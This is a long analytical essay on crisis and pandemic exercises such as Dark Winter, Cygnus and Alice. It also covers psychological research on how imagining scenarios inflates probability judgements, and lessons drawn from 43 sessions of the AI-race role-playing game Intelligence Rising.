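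The players met three times as the National Security Council, on 9, 15 and 22 December 2002 in the scenario. The script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), records what the controllers told them. At the first meeting they heard that Oklahoma City had 20 confirmed cases, that doctors suspected 30 more across three states, and that the country had 12 million doses of vaccine. They also saw a slide stating that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others. They did not see the assumptions behind the epidemic. *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006) lists these: secret releases in shopping malls had infected 3,000 people, each of them would infect ten more, and 30 per cent of patients would die.

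The players chose ring vaccination, which means vaccinating the people around each patient and the workers dealing with them. Health workers had used this method to eradicate smallpox. Here it would have taken about a million doses. At the second meeting a briefer told the players that the policy had lasted two days before "growing political pressure" forced wider vaccination, and that 1.25 million doses remained. By the third meeting no doses were left, and 16,000 people in 25 states had caught the disease. A last chart projected 30,000 cases by 3 January, 300,000 by 20 January and 3 million by 6 February, with a million deaths. The notes to the slide called these numbers "highly speculative". According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002), the players "watched helplessly" as the epidemic spread.

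Some of this helplessness was realistic. Smallpox takes 9 to 17 days to produce symptoms, and the vaccine saves people only if they receive it within three or four days of exposure. The attack had happened on 1 December, so no decision on the 9th could have helped the first 3,000. But the next wave of cases depended on how many people each patient infected while the government was isolating the sick and vaccinating their contacts, and the designers had already set that number at ten.

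### How much depends on the number ten

Other experts thought smallpox spread less easily. Two years before the exercise, a National Academies report had noted that where smallpox was not endemic, it spread mainly to close family members, even when many people were unvaccinated. A few months after Dark Winter, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) reviewed past outbreaks for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*. In most outbreaks, a patient infected fewer than two others on average. For their model they chose a rate of three new infections per patient, which they described as notably higher than most historical averages, and they also tried two and five.

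Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, of a British government laboratory at Porton Down, published a higher estimate in *Nature* that December. According to CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001), they expected four to six infections per case in a modern industrialised country, and perhaps 10 to 12 for a short time before doctors recognised the disease and hospitals took precautions. They thought that estimates of around two ignored the immunity people already had during past outbreaks, and that estimates of 10 to 20 came from atypical outbreaks.

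A calculation shows how much the choice matters. If the attack infects 3,000 people and each case infects *r* others, the next three generations of infection contain 3,000*r*, 3,000*r*² and 3,000*r*³ cases. The table adds these to the original 3,000 and applies the designers' death rate of 30 per cent.

| Infections per case (*r*) | Who used or proposed the rate | Cases in the third generation | Total cases | Deaths |
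|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dark Winter's designers | 3,000,000 | 3,333,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 6 | Gani and Leach, upper community rate | 648,000 | 777,000 | 233,000 |
| 4 | Gani and Leach, lower community rate | 192,000 | 255,000 | 77,000 |
| 3 | Meltzer and colleagues, main rate | 81,000 | 120,000 | 36,000 |
| 2 | Meltzer and colleagues, lowest rate | 24,000 | 45,000 | 13,500 |

The top row reproduces the million deaths on the players' last chart. With a rate of three, the same attack produces about one twenty-eighth as many cases. These totals are not forecasts, because the calculation assumes that nothing slows the disease and that it never runs out of people to infect. Meltzer and colleagues found that their model was also sensitive to the rate. With ten people infected at the start and no intervention, a rate of 1.5 gave 224,000 cases after a year, while a rate of three gave 774 billion,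 more than ninety times the number of people alive today.

Modellers handle an uncertain infection rate by running the model at several rates and showing all the results, which they call sensitivity analysis. *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools*, a paper by a US working group, recommended the practice because it makes the caveats explicit and shows which unknowns matter most. Dark Winter's players saw results for only one rate. They had been told that the numbers were speculative, but not that another defensible rate would have cut deaths by more than 90%.

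### The designers' defence

Barrett reports that the designers based the figure of ten on 34 outbreaks that travellers brought into Europe between 1958 and 1973, and on the assumption that a fifth of Americans were still immune. The Center for Health Security, the successor to the Hopkins centre, argues on its *Dark Winter* page that European victims could infect 10 to 20 others and that smallpox had never struck a population so mobile, dense and unvaccinated. According to Fox News, the designers called ten a conservative assumption. The director of the Hopkins centre often cited a German patient who had infected 17 people and a Yugoslav who had infected 38.

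Later research partly supports them. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) analysed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. The typical first patient infected two people. In outbreaks that spread mainly within a hospital, the median was 12, and it rose to 15 if nobody had recognised the first case as smallpox. Dark Winter began with an attack that nobody noticed for more than a week, in a country whose doctors had never seen the disease. Ten is a high but defensible rate for the first round of infection under those conditions.

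An infection rate of ten is much harder to defend for the second and third rounds, when the whole country knows about the outbreak. In Yugoslavia in 1972, the designers' best example, Meltzer and colleagues counted 11 cases in the first generation, 140 in the second and 23 in the third, so the rate fell from about 13 to 0.2. If Dark Winter's rate had been ten in the first round and 0.2 after that, its epidemic would have reached about 40,000 cases by the end of the third generation instead of 3.3 million.

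Yugoslavia vaccinated 18 million people, more than the whole US stock would have covered, so Americans could not simply have copied it. A more cautious calculation, in which each case infects ten people in the first round and five, the middle of Gani and Leach's range, in the next two, gives 933,000 cases. Even with the designers' opening rate, the total therefore varies more than twentyfold depending on how well the government responds. The players had met to decide on that response, but the projection included no effect from it. Part of the last tenfold increase was due to happen after new vaccine had begun to arrive at 12 million doses a month.

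J. Michael Lane, who had directed the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, made a similar objection in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*. By the time smallpox patients can infect anyone, they usually feel too ill to leave their beds, and Lane called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate them effectively. Barrett adds that the infection rate is not a fixed property of the virus. Most of Yugoslavia's cases were in Kosovo, a poor province with few good clinics, where up to 30 per cent of villagers were unvaccinated. Yet the man who brought the disease there infected none of the 37 passengers on his bus or the 21 people in his household.

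### Assumptions that turned into findings

By December 2001, *Dark Winter*, an article in the Ohio newspaper The Vindicator, was listing the exercise's scripted daily case numbers under the words "The results". *Scientific American* later reported that the exercise "predicts" up to a million dead and three million infected. Neither article included the infection rate that had produced the figures or the slide's warning that they were speculative, so readers could not tell that the number of deaths was an assumption rather than a finding.

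The organisers did something similar, though less obviously, when they published one of the exercise's assumptions as a finding. The Center for Health Security lists five findings, and the third is that US healthcare has no surge capability, meaning room to take in a sudden flood of patients. But the designers had told the players this on the first evening. In the Hopkins script, a slide at the first meeting says "No surge capacity in health care system". The claim may well have been true, and the designers probably had good evidence for it, but that evidence came from outside the exercise.

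The second finding, that "fault lines" divide federal, state and local government, came partly from the script and partly from the players. In the script, the governor of Texas closed the border with Oklahoma, Georgia's hospitals resisted their governor in court, and the FBI quarreled with the federal emergency agency. The players themselves decided to let each state set its own isolation policy, and their debates over federal and state roles were sometimes heated. A report that separated the players' actions from the scripted events would have given readers better evidence of how former officials handle such a conflict.

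One of the exercise's warnings, that the country would run short of vaccine, remains sound at any plausible infection rate. Meltzer and colleagues found that health workers in past outbreaks had used a median of 2,155 doses for each case, though the figure varied enormously. If the attack infected 3,000 people and each of them infected only two more, instead of the assumed ten, the 9,000 cases would need about 19 million doses at that median. The country had 12 million.

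Players also could not test the script's assumption that Iraq was probably behind the attack. At the last meeting, a memo described an Iraqi defector's claim that Iraq was responsible as "highly credible", although there was no forensic evidence. Barrett thinks this brought a political agenda into the exercise and put its other lessons at risk if the suggestion turned out to be false, as it later did.

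### Influence on US vaccination policy

Dark Winter's organisers and players soon took its message to Washington. A month after playing the President, Nunn told a House committee that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". Barrett writes that briefings for the vice-president and the national security adviser brought support for a national vaccination campaign, but his only source for this is SourceWatch, a volunteer-edited website. *Scientific American* reports that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, referred to the exercise several times, and that the government based its phased plan to offer vaccine to 10.5 million people partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models.

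This is good evidence that senior officials knew about Dark Winter and found it useful in argument, but it is much less clear whether it changed their decisions. The CDC had ordered 40 million doses of new vaccine before the exercise, and the players saw that order on one of their slides. Within four months, the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters had given the government much stronger reasons to fear bioterrorism, so officials might have adopted the same plan without Dark Winter. Few people accepted the offer of vaccination. *Scientific American* noted that the number of people vaccinated was closer to Lane's alternative, which was to vaccinate about 40,000 emergency workers and then the contacts of any patient.

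### Exercise Cygnus and the influenza plan

Dark Winter's designers let the players try to stop the epidemic but assumed that they would fail. The British planners of Cygnus started their scenario after the point when anyone might have tried to stop the spread. The scenario reflected the government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011 for influenza. In that strategy, the government assumed that a new flu virus would spread through the country whatever it did, and concentrated on coping with the consequences. This makes some sense for influenza. People can pass it on within a day or two of catching it, which leaves little time to trace their contacts, and a government can stockpile antiviral drugs and order a vaccine.

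The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined the strategy and the exercises in its first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024). Cygnus lasted three days and involved more than 950 people, from ministers to local emergency planners. The scenario began in the seventh week of a severe pandemic. Planners expected up to half the population to fall ill and 200,000 to 400,000 people to die. The exercise tested whether hospitals, care homes and government departments could cope. Jeremy Hunt, who took part as health secretary, told the Inquiry that officials had thought too much about managing mass deaths and too little about preventing them.

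The report on Cygnus concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and it listed 22 lessons, one of which concerned care homes. Hospitals planned to free beds by discharging patients into social care, but local planners doubted that care homes could look after them. This was a real finding, because people who knew the local services had looked at an existing plan and seen that it might not work. It also applied to any disease that filled the hospitals.

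The government acted on part of the list. Officials drafted emergency legislation, for example, and used it to write the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. But by June 2020 they had completed only eight of the 22 lessons. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic planning, and the board in charge of the work had stopped meeting for about a year. In the spring of 2020 hospitals discharged thousands of patients into care homes, many of them without a coronavirus test.

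### Exercise Alice and the unused warning

Britain had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, health officials held a much smaller tabletop exercise called Alice, about Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that had killed 38 people in South Korea the year before. The participants asked for a plan that compared quarantine with self-isolation, better arrangements to follow up patients' contacts, and attention to protective equipment. Britain needed all three in 2020. The Inquiry found that by then the country still had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that it could expand to pandemic scale.

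Cygnus used the wrong scenario for the pandemic that followed. Completing all 22 lessons would have left care homes and hospitals better prepared, but the government would still have had no means of mass contact tracing, because nobody in the exercise had needed any. Alice had a suitable scenario and produced the right warnings, but officials did too little about them. They had reason to treat the subject as minor, since the national risk assessment described outbreaks of new infectious diseases other than influenza as killing a few hundred people at most.

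The planners can fairly reply that this is hindsight. Influenza had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and it would have been negligent not to prepare for another. The Inquiry accepted that giving influenza priority was understandable, but objected that this priority had effectively excluded other diseases. It concluded that the United Kingdom had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". A plan based wholly on Alice would also have had gaps, because MERS spreads mainly from people who are visibly ill, often in hospitals, whereas many people passed on Covid-19 before they had symptoms.

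### How exercises came to stand for readiness

The Inquiry records that in 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed the country to be among the best prepared in the world. The Global Health Security Index, published that October, ranked it second of 195 countries, behind the United States. The successor to the Hopkins centre that had designed Dark Winter helped to produce the index, which gave countries credit for exercising their response plans. Outsiders could see that Britain had a pandemic strategy and held large exercises. But the government did not publish the report on Cygnus, the largest recent exercise, until October 2020, so outsiders could not see that it had shown the plans to be insufficient. The Alice report came out a year later, in response to a freedom of information request.

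Nobody can say how much of this false confidence came from the exercises. Britain's respected scientists, its national health service and the limited damage it suffered in the mild influenza pandemic of 2009 may also have contributed. People who had read the Cygnus report had less excuse for complacency than people who had only heard that the exercise took place, but even a careful reader would have learned only how the country might cope with influenza. Officials who attend a single AI crisis exercise can make the same mistake if they assume that practice with one kind of incident prepares them for every kind.

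The preparations for influenza were only partly useful against Covid-19. The draft legislation needed modest changes, and the warning about care homes applied in full. The stockpile of antiviral drugs was useless. The protective equipment the government had stored helped hospitals in the first weeks, but it included no gowns.

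## Experiments on whether imagining a scenario makes it seem likelier

The players in Dark Winter and Cygnus each worked through a single epidemic in detail. Some may have left thinking such an epidemic likelier than they had before, although an invented outbreak is no evidence of how often real ones happen. Psychologists began testing in the 1970s whether imagining a scenario vividly makes it seem likelier. They found this bias in students and professional forecasters, but mostly with short written descriptions. Much less is known about how a day of play affects experienced officials.

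### Imagining an election result

For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did.

Both groups had the same news, and everyone already knew that either man could win. Imagining the result therefore gave them no new facts or possibilities to consider, but it still led the groups to make different forecasts, which could not both be right.

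Earlier researchers had thought that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem likelier by creating causal links. Carroll asked some students to explain the event as well as imagine it, and their answers were no different. He attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. People who have just pictured Carter winning find it easy to picture again.

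His second experiment gave a weaker result. He asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for the previous college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl, one of the prestigious games at the end of the season. But the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found the effect again with more personal events. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them.

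### A story and its parts

Carroll's students could not be shown to have broken any rule of probability, since nobody knows the correct chance of a Carter victory. Other experiments use a rule that holds whatever the correct numbers are. The probability that two events both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The last term is never more than 1, so the product is never more than P(A). Swapping A and B shows that it is also never more than P(B). A conjunction (two or more things happening together) therefore cannot be likelier than any of its parts. For example, every future in which an earthquake causes a deadly flood is also a future with a deadly flood.

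Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether forecasts obey this rule. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. In April they had put similar questions to 245 Canadian students. The table gives the average (geometric mean) estimates for these events and a third pair.

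| Event in 1983 | Estimate for the event alone | Cause added to the description | Estimate for cause and event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | A Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

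The forecasters who read the longer description gave an estimate more than three times as high, although that description covered a narrower event. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is once the cause has happened, and then adjust that figure too little for the chance that the cause never happens.

The added cause made the least difference, proportionally, in the flood question. The effect was also smaller for oil than for Poland, and Tversky and Kahneman speculate that anyone who reads about a large drop in consumption will think of high prices anyway. A less obvious cause can make more difference, as they found with crime stories. They gave 171 students a description of a businessman under police investigation and a list of possible conclusions. For half of the students, one conclusion was that he had killed an employee. For the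 rest, it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. When no motive was given, 23 per cent ranked the killing as likelier than the man being a drug addict, compared with 50 per cent when the motive was included. They found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and does not come to mind unprompted, which are the qualities that professional scenario writers look for in a cause.

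Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one description, so none contradicted himself. But many people make the error even when they see both statements. When 115 students were asked whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58 per cent judged the second more likely. The figure fell to 29 per cent when the man over 55 was a different person, so the link between age and heart attacks accounted for much of the error.

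The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that the wording of the questions produces many such errors. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* summarises his argument that the errors can disappear when researchers ask about frequencies (how many people in a hundred) instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves reported ways of reducing the error. People who run exercises may therefore get better answers by asking better questions. This helps less with a crisis that has never happened. An organiser can still ask in how many of a hundred such years a government would lose control of an AI system, but there is no group of similar years to count.

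### Eight likely steps

As a story gets longer, the gap between how likely it feels and how likely it is grows. Suppose an exercise follows a chain of eight events, each with a probability of 0.8 given that all the earlier ones have happened. Most people would call each step likely. The right-hand column shows the product of the steps' probabilities.

| Step | Event | Probability that the story has held so far |
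|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new AI model can break into banking systems | 0.80 |
| 2 | Testing before release misses this | 0.64 |
| 3 | The company releases the model | 0.51 |
| 4 | A criminal group gets access to it | 0.41 |
| 5 | The group attacks a bank | 0.33 |
| 6 | The attack succeeds | 0.26 |
| 7 | Customers hear of it and withdraw their money | 0.21 |
| 8 | The regulator closes the bank | 0.17 |

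A story with eight steps, each with a probability of 0.8 given the steps before it, has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. A participant who judges the story by how likely a typical step is will overestimate its probability almost fivefold. Each step would need a probability of about 0.92 for the story to have an even chance of coming true.

The chain has a 0.83 probability of breaking somewhere, spread over eight different endings. The probability that it breaks at the first step is 0.20, at the second 0.16, and at the last only 0.04. The complete story, at 0.17, is therefore likelier than any single alternative except the one in which the model is harmless. Someone who compares stories one at a time will find it relatively likely, even though it is about five times likelier to fail than to come true. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios mislead planners in this way. It is easy to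 narrate the one series of likely steps through which a careful plan succeeds, but the plan can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. The same error can produce false confidence in a plan as easily as exaggerated fear of a disaster.

The bank's closure is more likely than the story as a whole, because the regulator might also close it after an attack by an employee or because of bad loans. A sceptic can also make a danger look too small by listing many steps and giving each too low a probability. If testing has missed the flaw, the company will almost certainly release the model, so 0.8 is too low for step 3. If four of the eight steps should be given 0.99, the story's probability rises to 0.39.

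### Probabilities that sum to more than one

An organiser might present several stories to avoid the dangers of a single one. This helps people think of other outcomes, but it can also raise their total estimate. In the flood question, students gave a deadly flood from any cause a 2.2 per cent chance, while others gave a flood from one cause 3.1 per cent. If the second group had also judged floods from hurricanes and burst dams, its total could only have grown.

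Splitting an outcome into paths has this effect because people tend to judge each path without thinking about the others that compete with it. They are also reluctant to give a probability near zero to something they have just imagined. Suppose one panel puts the chance of a serious AI accident next year at 10 per cent. A second panel receives a list of ten mutually exclusive causes and gives each 3 per cent, for a total of 30 per cent. The second panel may be wrong, or the first may have forgotten some of the causes.

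The probabilities must sum to exactly one only when the list covers every possible future, including the one in which nothing happens, and no two of the futures can occur together. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran scenario exercises of this sort with political experts, which he describes in his book *Expert Political Judgment*, and their probabilities summed to more than one. If an expert gives three competing futures probabilities of 50, 40 and 40 per cent, for example, the total is 130 per cent, so at least one of them is too high.

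Tetlock's open-minded experts, whom he called foxes, were more vulnerable to this effect than his hedgehogs, who held to one big theory. CXO Advisory's summary of his book lists it as the danger of open-mindedness. But foxes also learned more from events. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who were surprised by an outcome changed their beliefs by 59 per cent of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19 per cent. Perhaps foxes' willingness to take new possibilities seriously helps them learn from real events but also leads them to overrate invented scenarios. Inviting only hedgehogs to an exercise would be a poor remedy, since they forecast worse overall. Organisers of a later forecasting tournament trained people to think of more futures and also to check that the probabilities did not add up to more than one.

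### Levine and Schelling on crisis games

Researchers at RAND had argued about the same danger before any of these experiments. *Crisis Games and RAND* (A Horse of Peas, 2007), a post on a wargaming blog, describes how Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones circulated drafts about crisis games through RAND's internal mail in 1964. The games mostly rehearsed confrontations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Levine thought the arguments were still relevant in 1991 and republished them as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

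Levine worried that playing a plausible scenario would make it seem probable to the players, because it would feel more real than the scenarios they had not played. He also thought that games were a poor source of ideas to study, since they combined "ersatz history" with "ersatz people". The scenario was far removed from present events, and the players did not resemble the leaders they were playing. Finally, he warned that if a game's result is worded so that it can pass for a confirmed policy conclusion, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so ...". The newspaper that printed Dark Winter's scripted case numbers as "The results" made almost exactly this mistake.

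Jones answered the charge of ersatz history by saying that a designer could start from that day's newspapers and add only future equipment, because disputes such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus would probably last for years. He said only that he could think of worse methods, such as preparing to fight the last war again.

Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, defended games in which two or more groups make decisions without knowing everything the others know or plan. Such games can produce misunderstandings, bluffs and threats that one person, or one team working together, cannot produce by thinking. A Horse of Peas also quotes his comparison with a picture that contains a hidden face. The artist cannot tell how hard the face is to find because he put it there, so he has to show the picture to someone else. In the same way, a planner cannot judge alone whether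 an adversary will understand a signal.

Schelling made the same point in a later essay, which Conversable Economist (2020) quotes. He wrote that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him" or her. He granted that games also motivate people and help them memorise facts, but he thought only the surprises they produce set them apart from analysis in principle.

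Levine and Schelling were largely talking about different things. Schelling argued that a game can add an item to the list of what might happen, while Levine's concern was that it doesn't show how likely that item is. In practice the two issues are hard to separate. Tversky and Kahneman found that a cause raises the judged probability of an event most when it is plausible and people would not have thought of it. Schelling hoped games would find possibilities of this kind, so there is more reason for Levine's worry when a game works well by Schelling's standard.

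Schelling's defence also applies to fewer exercises than its popularity suggests. The players in Dark Winter sat together as one council and reacted to a script, with no opponent who could misread them. Such an exercise can still reveal disagreements between officials, but its designers supply most of the surprises about the enemy or the disease.

### When a change of belief is a correction

Defenders of vivid scenarios can reply that the change in belief is often an improvement. Perhaps the forecasters in Istanbul who estimated 0.14 per cent had not thought of an invasion of Poland, and the others gave a higher estimate because they had been reminded of a serious danger. The conjunction rule implies that the two averages cannot both be right, but not which one is wrong. Neither event happened in 1983, but that was to be expected at probabilities below 1 per cent, so it reveals little about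 which group was closer.

This is a good defence of the forecasters, but it works less well for the other experiments. Carroll's students already knew that either Carter or Ford could win, so imagining one of the results did not fill a gap in their knowledge. The defence also fails for experts whose probabilities sum to more than one. An expert who discovers a neglected future is right to raise its probability, but then has to lower the probability of some other future.

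When a scenario does reveal a neglected danger, how far the belief moves should depend on how probable that danger is. Suppose an official puts the chance that a cyberattack will close a bank next year at 2 per cent, thinking only of ordinary criminal gangs. An exercise then introduces a gang with a stolen AI model. The official decides that such a theft has a 5 per cent chance and would lead to a bank closure one time in five. That adds 1 percentage point, so the new estimate should be about 3 per cent. If the official leaves the session saying 20 per cent, something other than the added risk of theft has raised the estimate. Even the 5 per cent is suspect if the official chose it straight after watching the theft play out.

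People may be more likely to give too much weight to a game than to a written story. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, argue that players live through a story instead of reading it, and that games are both powerful and dangerous because of how people absorb the experience. They base this partly on an experiment in which students read either a plain or a suspenseful account of how George Washington became president. Those who read the suspenseful version took longer to confirm that he was the first president, although they all knew it. Perla and McGrady concede that this "doesn't prove much", and the experiment involved reading rather than playing a game.

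President Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about a biological attack, and it reportedly affected him more than anything he had learned from official sources. The White House held its own bioterrorism game in March 1998, around the time he read the book. Clinton called a special cabinet meeting in April and then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. This could be an example of vivid-scenario bias, or of a president finally noticing a real threat. But Clinton also asked intelligence experts to assess whether the novel was credible, which was sensible because they could draw on evidence that the novelist had not invented.

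### Studies of beliefs about AI

Few studies have measured what people believe about AI before and after a scenario or a game. The closest recent example is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports on a Harvard University event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Before and after it, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment if its development continued unimpeded. The average estimate rose by 6 percentage points. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 of the 35 who did raised it. The median estimate afterwards was 70 per cent.

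The 15 people who had known only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Their average rose by 12 points, and none of them lowered their estimate. Before the event, people's estimates had not varied significantly with how much they knew. This group may have had the most to learn or been the easiest to sway, and the survey's design cannot distinguish between the two. The survey also had no comparison group, and the audience heard arguments as well as whatever stories the speakers told.

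*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested vividness more directly. In two experiments, an AI system helped people imagine a future episode in their own lives, supplying the structure and physical detail while they supplied the feelings. Imagining the episode made a distant risk feel closer than an expert's written description did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). The effect on attitudes was less consistent. The result supports only part of Levine's worry, because the risks concerned science funding and satellites rather than AI, and a risk can feel close without seeming probable.

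In a much smaller experiment, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of an online group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half, chosen at random, first imagined being the US president and hearing that China had made an AI breakthrough. The results tentatively suggest that imagining this raised their estimates of cooperation, the opposite of what would happen if imagining a conflict made people expect one. With so few participants, the results justify little more than running a larger trial.

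Random assignment can isolate the effect of vividness only if the texts are otherwise similar. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly gave AI experts one of four texts. One was an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which the survey describes as a vivid scenario of the near future, and another was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. The texts had different authors and made different arguments, so a difference in the experts' reactions could not be attributed to vividness alone.

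Some AI scenarios barely change people's beliefs. In March 2024 researchers gave Americans a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers ranging from software engineers to nurses. The predicted date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the most distant one. One of the researchers, Anil Menon, called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". The texts gave only a forecast, so a story that followed someone through losing a job might have had more effect.

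## Intelligence Rising: lessons from 43 games about an AI race

The designers of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI, wanted to change what people believe about the technology. The first purpose listed on *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, is to make very powerful AI and its risks "feel more plausible". Three of the designers later reviewed 43 games and published lessons for policymakers. The game seems to be a good way to introduce people to the subject, but much of what the designers learned from it was already in the rules.

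### How the game works

The game grew out of unstructured role-plays in which players could take almost any role and the facilitator decided what happened. The published lessons come from a version in which two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. Each round represents two years. A session lasts about four hours and usually reaches the 2030s.

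In every round, each team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, from drafting a law to blockading Taiwan. The teams commit to their actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out all the results together. Under the rules in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of briefing slides for players, at least one of the two actions must be public, and the other can be secret.

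Each team also has "AI talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power, and must assign all of it to research or products every round. Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances unlock which others. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the game means a system that pursues goals, or a set of specialised AI services that together are about as powerful. The designers call both radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

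The facilitator keeps scores for each team's military ("hard") power, soft power, cyber power and budget. New technology raises these scores. In the slides, for example, a tool for automated propaganda adds one point of soft power. When an action could fail, the facilitator rolls six-sided dice, and a five or six is a success. Global stability also has a score, which starts at 7 out of 10.

A team wins if one of its scores stays three points above the next highest for a full round, or if it safely develops transformative AI. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if any team develops transformative AI without enough safety measures. The facilitator has a great deal of discretion in narrating events and judging unusual actions. Facilitators differed slightly on some important rulings, such as what happens when a government tries to nationalise a company and how safe a finished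 AI system is.

### Who played and who drew the lessons

Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran the 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, sometimes together, for almost 200 hours of play. All three had helped to design the game and are authors of the paper on its lessons. According to the paper, the team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes such as espionage, military threats and agreements, and they did so for 17 games. Alexander Saeri, a fourth author who was not a facilitator, gave each of the others their own forms to refresh their memories. The facilitators then wrote separate lists of lessons and met to sort them, as notes on a virtual board, into groups that they named together.

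Writing the lists separately was a sensible precaution, but the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years and acknowledge that their reflections are not independent. They had forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for the rest, helped in some cases by a report written for the client. Dramatic endings may count for more than they should, because a betrayal in the last round is easier to recall years later than a session that fizzled out. The paper contains few figures that could correct for this. It describes most trends as happening "often" or "in quite a few games", although the forms could have supplied counts for 17 games. Even exact counts from all 43 would be poor evidence of real-world odds, because the games varied so much.

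The facilitators also had room to bring in opinions they already held. One question they set themselves was what policymakers needed to hear about AI. Their first answer was that AI poses risks ranging from disinformation to existential catastrophe. This may well be right, but they support it with other people's research and cite no events from the 43 games.

The players were an unusual group. Five games took place at conferences run by the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and in which many people work on AI risk. Existing groups, such as a university course, a think tank or an AI company, arranged the other 38 games, usually with 8 to 12 players. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Most of the groups were in Europe or North America. Most of the paper's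 advice is for governments, but its list of client groups has no category for them.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that expert players make more realistic moves. But experts who have read the same papers about AI races may act them out. If they play the head of Tencent as a character from those papers, the game's results will reflect the papers' assumptions back to their authors.

### Companies that race

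When research is public, the companies almost always race each other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe company teams that spend much of their time persuading governments that safety matters, then assign most of their own researchers to building more powerful AI and leave safety until the end.

The designers built in most of the pressure to race, and they write that they intended companies to race ahead unless governments acted early. They deliberately made talent scarce. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) explain that this rule creates "adversarial tension" and pushes players towards more creative solutions. No team may leave its researchers idle, and new products bring in money that can buy more talent. A company can win by becoming much richer than everyone else, and AI products are an obvious way to do that. Racing under these rules is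 therefore mainly evidence that the teams understood the rules.

The facilitator can also bring the teams closer together by announcing a breakthrough as an independent discovery. Several teams then often reach transformative AI in the last round. Each has to pass its own safety roll, and a single failure spoils the ending for everyone. If each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70 per cent with one developer, 49 per cent with two and 34 per cent with three. A crowded finish is therefore more dangerous even if no team cuts corners. This is a reasonable model of the danger, but the extra risk follows from multiplying the probabilities and can be calculated without playing the game.

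One result did depend on the players. No team ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice of waiting in almost every game and many of these players knew and cared about AI safety. Players could evidently hold back when there were rounds left to play. In some games they agreed to pause before anyone reached the top of the technology tree, and this often prevented a catastrophe.

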